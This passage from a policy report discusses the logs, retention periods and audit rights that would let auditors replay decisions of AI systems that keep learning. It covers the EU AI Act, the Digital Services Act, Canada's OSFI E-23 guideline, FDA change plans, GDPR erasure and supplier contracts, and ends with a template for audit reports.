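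| Canada's Guideline E-23 (from May 2027) | Financial institutions document their models | No single period | The financial regulator, OSFI | Neither by name |
| US change plans for AI medical devices | Manufacturers keep design and change records | The device's expected life, and at least two years from release | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Comparison of changed and unchanged versions, but no replay of past decisions |

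### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies most of its record-keeping duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary walking app or news recommender usually falls outside both, so the Act does not require its operator to keep a decision log.

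The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Compliance guides written before then may give the old deadline.

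The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

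Suppose such a system checks 10,000 faces and reports 20 matches. With a log that holds only the minimum contents, an auditor can examine the 20 matches but can't look for a wanted person among the other 9,980 faces or test a lower matching threshold. Keeping all 10,000 faces would allow both tests but would also create a large store of images of people nobody was looking for.

Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Three years after a disputed decision, an auditor may therefore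 find a full description of the system but no record of the decision.

Six months is too short for many replay audits. A lender that wants to know whether borrowers default within a year can't connect approvals to outcomes if it deletes the approval records after six months. If a system has updated itself every month for two years, a six-month log covers only the last 6 of 24 updates, and an auditor can't test how the earlier data changed it. A suitable period for such a system would arguably last as long as the data still affect its decisions, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

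The AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The rule, included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, does not specify a test. A frozen-log replay would be poor evidence of compliance, because it holds fixed the later data that a feedback loop would change. Comparing cases decided by the learning system with a randomly chosen group decided by a fixed rule would be much better evidence.

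The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that a system learns in use are exempt if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them in the original check, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes* explains. The provider must describe these changes in the instructions for use.

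That description gives an auditor something definite to check. If a lender's plan allows the minimum credit score for approval to move between 600 and 640, the auditor can rebuild the learner at each update and compare its threshold with those limits. A threshold of 645 in May would mean the system had moved outside the plan, even if the replay reproduced every recorded decision.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment in which its provider could plan for learning, and the European Parliament and Council did not say whether ordinary learning in such a system counts as a significant design change.

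National authorities will be able to inspect the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 74* also gives them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. They may see source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large platforms and search engines. It can order access to these systems, require explanations and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. An early order to keep records may matter more to an auditor than the right to inspect, because a company can otherwise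 lawfully delete many logs after six months.

### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks from recommender systems, at least once a year. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. The platform must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. If the auditors could not examine something, they must explain why in their report.

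The European Commission set the audit methods in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance, and their tests may include measurements and experiments on algorithms. An auditor may therefore use replay, but a platform can pass the audit without it.

Regulators can demand data and ask a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Approved researchers can apply for unpublished data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. The examples of such data in those rules include data about recommendations and the results of live trials. This data could support many of the calculations an auditor would want to make, if the platform stored the probabilities of its choices.

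The Commission's investigation of the social network X shows what regulators can obtain in practice. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to the system. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and requested access to technical interfaces to examine how content and accounts spread. With this evidence, investigators could work out when the algorithm changed and compare which posts spread before and after. They could not be sure that the algorithm caused any difference, because the news and users' interests also change. Replaying individual recommendations would require a record of the posts X could have shown and the probability of showing each one, which internal documents may not contain.

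Outside researchers had access to much less data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Public posts and view counts alone would not have been enough for off-policy evaluation anyway.

The two EU laws overlap when a platform contains a high-risk AI system. The platform's existing risk assessments and audits are the starting point for examining that system. However, authorities need the company's agreement to use information from a case under one law to enforce the other. A log that a regulator obtains in a platform investigation may therefore be unavailable for an AI Act case about the same recommender.

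### Changing models in banks and medical devices

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers machine learning as well as traditional actuarial models. Institutions complained that the guideline's definition of a model was too broad. OSFI replied that the breadth was intentional and that institutions should manage each model according to its risk rating.

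The guideline sets principles instead of prescribing particular tests. Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release* lists validation, outside suppliers, data lineage and the model's life cycle among the topics that OSFI updated. An auditor needs data lineage, a record of where data came from and what happened to them, to find every record from one source and retrain the model without those records. A bank could reasonably use this deletion test as part of validating a high-risk model that keeps learning, but it would be excessive for a simple model that predicts how busy a branch will be.

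The FDA approves some changes to medical devices before they happen. Its guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, explains what a manufacturer should submit. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates will reach users. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

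The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need new approval. The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each modification separately with the unmodified device, and to consider their combined effect. Suppose a new training set and a lower alarm threshold each help a device find 3 per cent more tumours. If both changes catch the same tumours, using them together adds only 3 per cent. If each causes different false alarms, the combined device may be worse for patients, even though each change looked useful by itself.

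These comparisons show how versions perform on test data, but not how last month's patients would have fared under a different version, especially if doctors changed treatment because of the device's output. To find that out, a manufacturer has to store the device's live outputs, the doctors' decisions and what happened to the patients.

### Keeping records that people can erase

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure. That right has exceptions, including for data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Still, a company would find it hard to justify keeping everything indefinitely because an auditor might want it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A company should therefore decide which records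 fall under which rule before it receives its first erasure request.

Erasing records can make a correct audit look wrong. Suppose a lender approved applicants with credit scores between 600 and 619 with a probability of 0.2. It approved 400 of 2,000 such applicants, and 32 of the 400 defaulted. An auditor estimates that 8.0 per cent (32 ÷ 400) would have defaulted if the lender had approved everyone in this range. The lender later erases the records of 12 borrowers, 6 of whom had defaulted. A second auditor finds 26 defaults among 388 loans, or 6.7 per cent. If the lender recorded how many defaulters and non-defaulters it erased, the two auditors can reconcile their figures without knowing who those borrowers were.

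Companies can also reduce the personal information they keep long term by deleting individual records and keeping only totals. For a fixed target rule, a second auditor can still recalculate the self-normalised estimate and the effective sample size from three totals: the sum of the weights, the sum of the squared weights and the sum of the weighted outcomes. However, the auditor can't use these totals to check whether the weights were right or to evaluate another rule.

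Erasing data creates a further problem when the system learns, because the data may already have changed it. Without those data, a replay from the beginning may no longer reproduce the system, even if the auditor changes nothing else. If the company kept a copy of the system from after the affected updates, an auditor can replay later decisions from that copy. The auditor still can't test what the system learned from the erased data. The copy may also contain personal information, so it needs a deletion date too.

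Tests for discrimination are especially hard to repeat. EU law allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when no other data would do. The provision specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. But the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may access them. The law leaves unclear whether an outside auditor working for the company counts as another party. It is safest to settle that question first and schedule any second analysis before the data must be deleted. The second team should run the analysis on the company's own computers and take away only code and group totals.

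### Trade secrets and a second audit

An auditor can check a recorded decision, or see how a new model answers old inputs, just by running the model. A company can permit this through a restricted interface, which reveals very little about how the system works. A deletion test is more intrusive because it requires the training data and the training code.

Under the AI Act, a national authority that wants that program must show that data and documents are not enough. It would have a good argument, since it can't tell from documents exactly what a system would have learned from different data. The company could instead offer to run the learner on datasets that the authority has altered. The authority should then include an unaltered dataset and one with a known planted effect, without telling the company which is which. If the results for those two are wrong, the authority has reason to distrust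 the rest.

Platforms can object to a researcher's request under the Digital Services Act if the data would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to change the request. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data. If the credit agency believed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a data-protection authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

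The court also held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. An auditor can find this out by rerunning the stored rule with, say, a higher income.

Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control where a second audit takes place and who sees the results, but it hardly justifies letting the company choose the only auditor. A regulator can appoint another team, bind it to confidentiality and let it work on the company's premises.

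### When the supplier has the evidence

Suppose an employer uses one company's recruitment software, which sends applications to another company's language model. The employer has to deal with a rejected candidate but may have only a score. The software company knows how it calculated the score, and the model company has the exact model version and perhaps the model's original replies.

The AI Act requires the software company and the employer to keep the logs they each control, but it does not directly require the model company to keep its own logs of the exchange. The European Parliament and Council require the software company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help needed for compliance, and have added fines for breaking that rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The employer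 is not a party to that agreement, so it needs similar terms in its own contract.

If an authority can't get information about a general-purpose model that it needs for an investigation, it can ask the AI Office under *Article 75*. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The employer can't use this procedure to answer a candidate.

Canadian banks face the same problem. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns the banks' suppliers to expect stricter demands for managing model risk, and Barry Sookman's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* says these demands will further complicate contracts. A useful contract would require the supplier to keep specified records for a set period, provide reruns on the original model version, and give notice before withdrawing that version. If the supplier will not provide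 reruns, the buyer should at least store every input and output itself.

A contract doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. An employer can test whether its records are retrievable by picking ten old decisions at random once a year and asking the responsible staff and suppliers for the full records.

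### Whether to require replayable records

An audit can be repeatable and still give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, deleting one failure lowers a learner's expected success rate by 12 percentage points, but every frozen-log replay shows no effect. Two independent teams using these replays would agree on the same wrong answer. A law that rewarded agreement between replays could give official approval to a false finding.

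Requiring audits to be repeatable could encourage companies to answer the easier question of whether a decision can be reproduced. A lender might prove that it can reproduce every refusal exactly, when applicants want to know whether a different rule would have treated them more fairly. Engineers might spend heavily on making a language model's output identical each time and never introduce the random choices that would let an auditor compare rules.

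These are good reasons not to treat replay as proof that a system is fair or safe, but much weaker reasons not to keep the records. If the log is good, someone can later ask a better question than the first auditor did, but nobody can go back and record a probability that the system never stored. Storage space is rarely the obstacle, since one four-byte probability for each of a million decisions a day takes up about 1.5 gigabytes a year, although calculating the probabilities can take more resources.

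Privacy is a more serious objection, and because of it a duty to keep complete records should not cover every app that learns. The duty makes most sense for systems that decide about credit, jobs, medical care or liberty, where people may need to challenge a decision months later. The law could require operators of these systems to keep inputs, choice probabilities, versions and updates until the relevant outcomes are known and the time for complaints has passed. It should let auditors choose the question and the method, and should not require identical output where small differences don't affect decisions.

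The AI Act could support counterfactual replay without another amendment. Its logging rule already requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, and standards bodies are still preparing the technical standards. Those standards could include choice probabilities and the order of updates among the items to log for high-risk systems that keep learning.

### What the audit report should contain

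A report should let another auditor repeat the calculation and judge whether it was the right one. The table applies this standard to the audit of the lender that approved some applicants at random.

| What to report | Example from the lender's audit |
|---|---|
| The question, who chose it and when | What share of applicants scoring 600–619 would have defaulted within a year if the lender had approved them all? The regulator registered this question before anyone examined the outcomes. |
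| What the auditor changed and held fixed | The approval probability rises from 0.2 to 1. The applicants and their scores stay as recorded. |
| The system | Hashes and dates of use for the scoring model, decision rule and settings |
| The records | The log's hash, 2,000 applicants, 400 loans, and a list of exclusions with reasons |
| Unchanged replay | Scores matched for 1,996 applicants and approval probabilities for all 2,000. The report describes the four mismatches. |
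| The calculation | Code, software versions and random seeds. The 400 loans each have a weight of 5, for an effective sample size of 400. |
| The result and its uncertainty | 32 defaults, or 8.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 10.7 per cent |
| What the audit could have missed | In simulated logs with a true rate of 12 per cent, the test detected a difference from 8 per cent about 80 times in 100. |
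| Assumptions that the log can't test | Approving everyone in this range would not attract riskier applicants or change how borrowers repay. |
| Departures from the plan | Every added or abandoned analysis, including those that found nothing |
| Missing access | The auditor asked the supplier for its training data but received only a summary. |
| Access for the next auditor | Who can grant permission, when the lender will delete the records, and how it will count earlier erasures |
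| Independence | Who selected and paid the auditor, and whether the lender could change the report |

The public version may have to leave out personal data and trade secrets. If so, the auditor should deposit the full version with a regulator or another trusted body, and state in the public version what is missing and who holds it.

Before finishing, the auditor should ask a colleague who did not work on the audit to reproduce the 8.0 per cent figure using only the report and its files. If the colleague has to ask which loans to exclude or which version of the code to run, the auditor should add the answer to the report.
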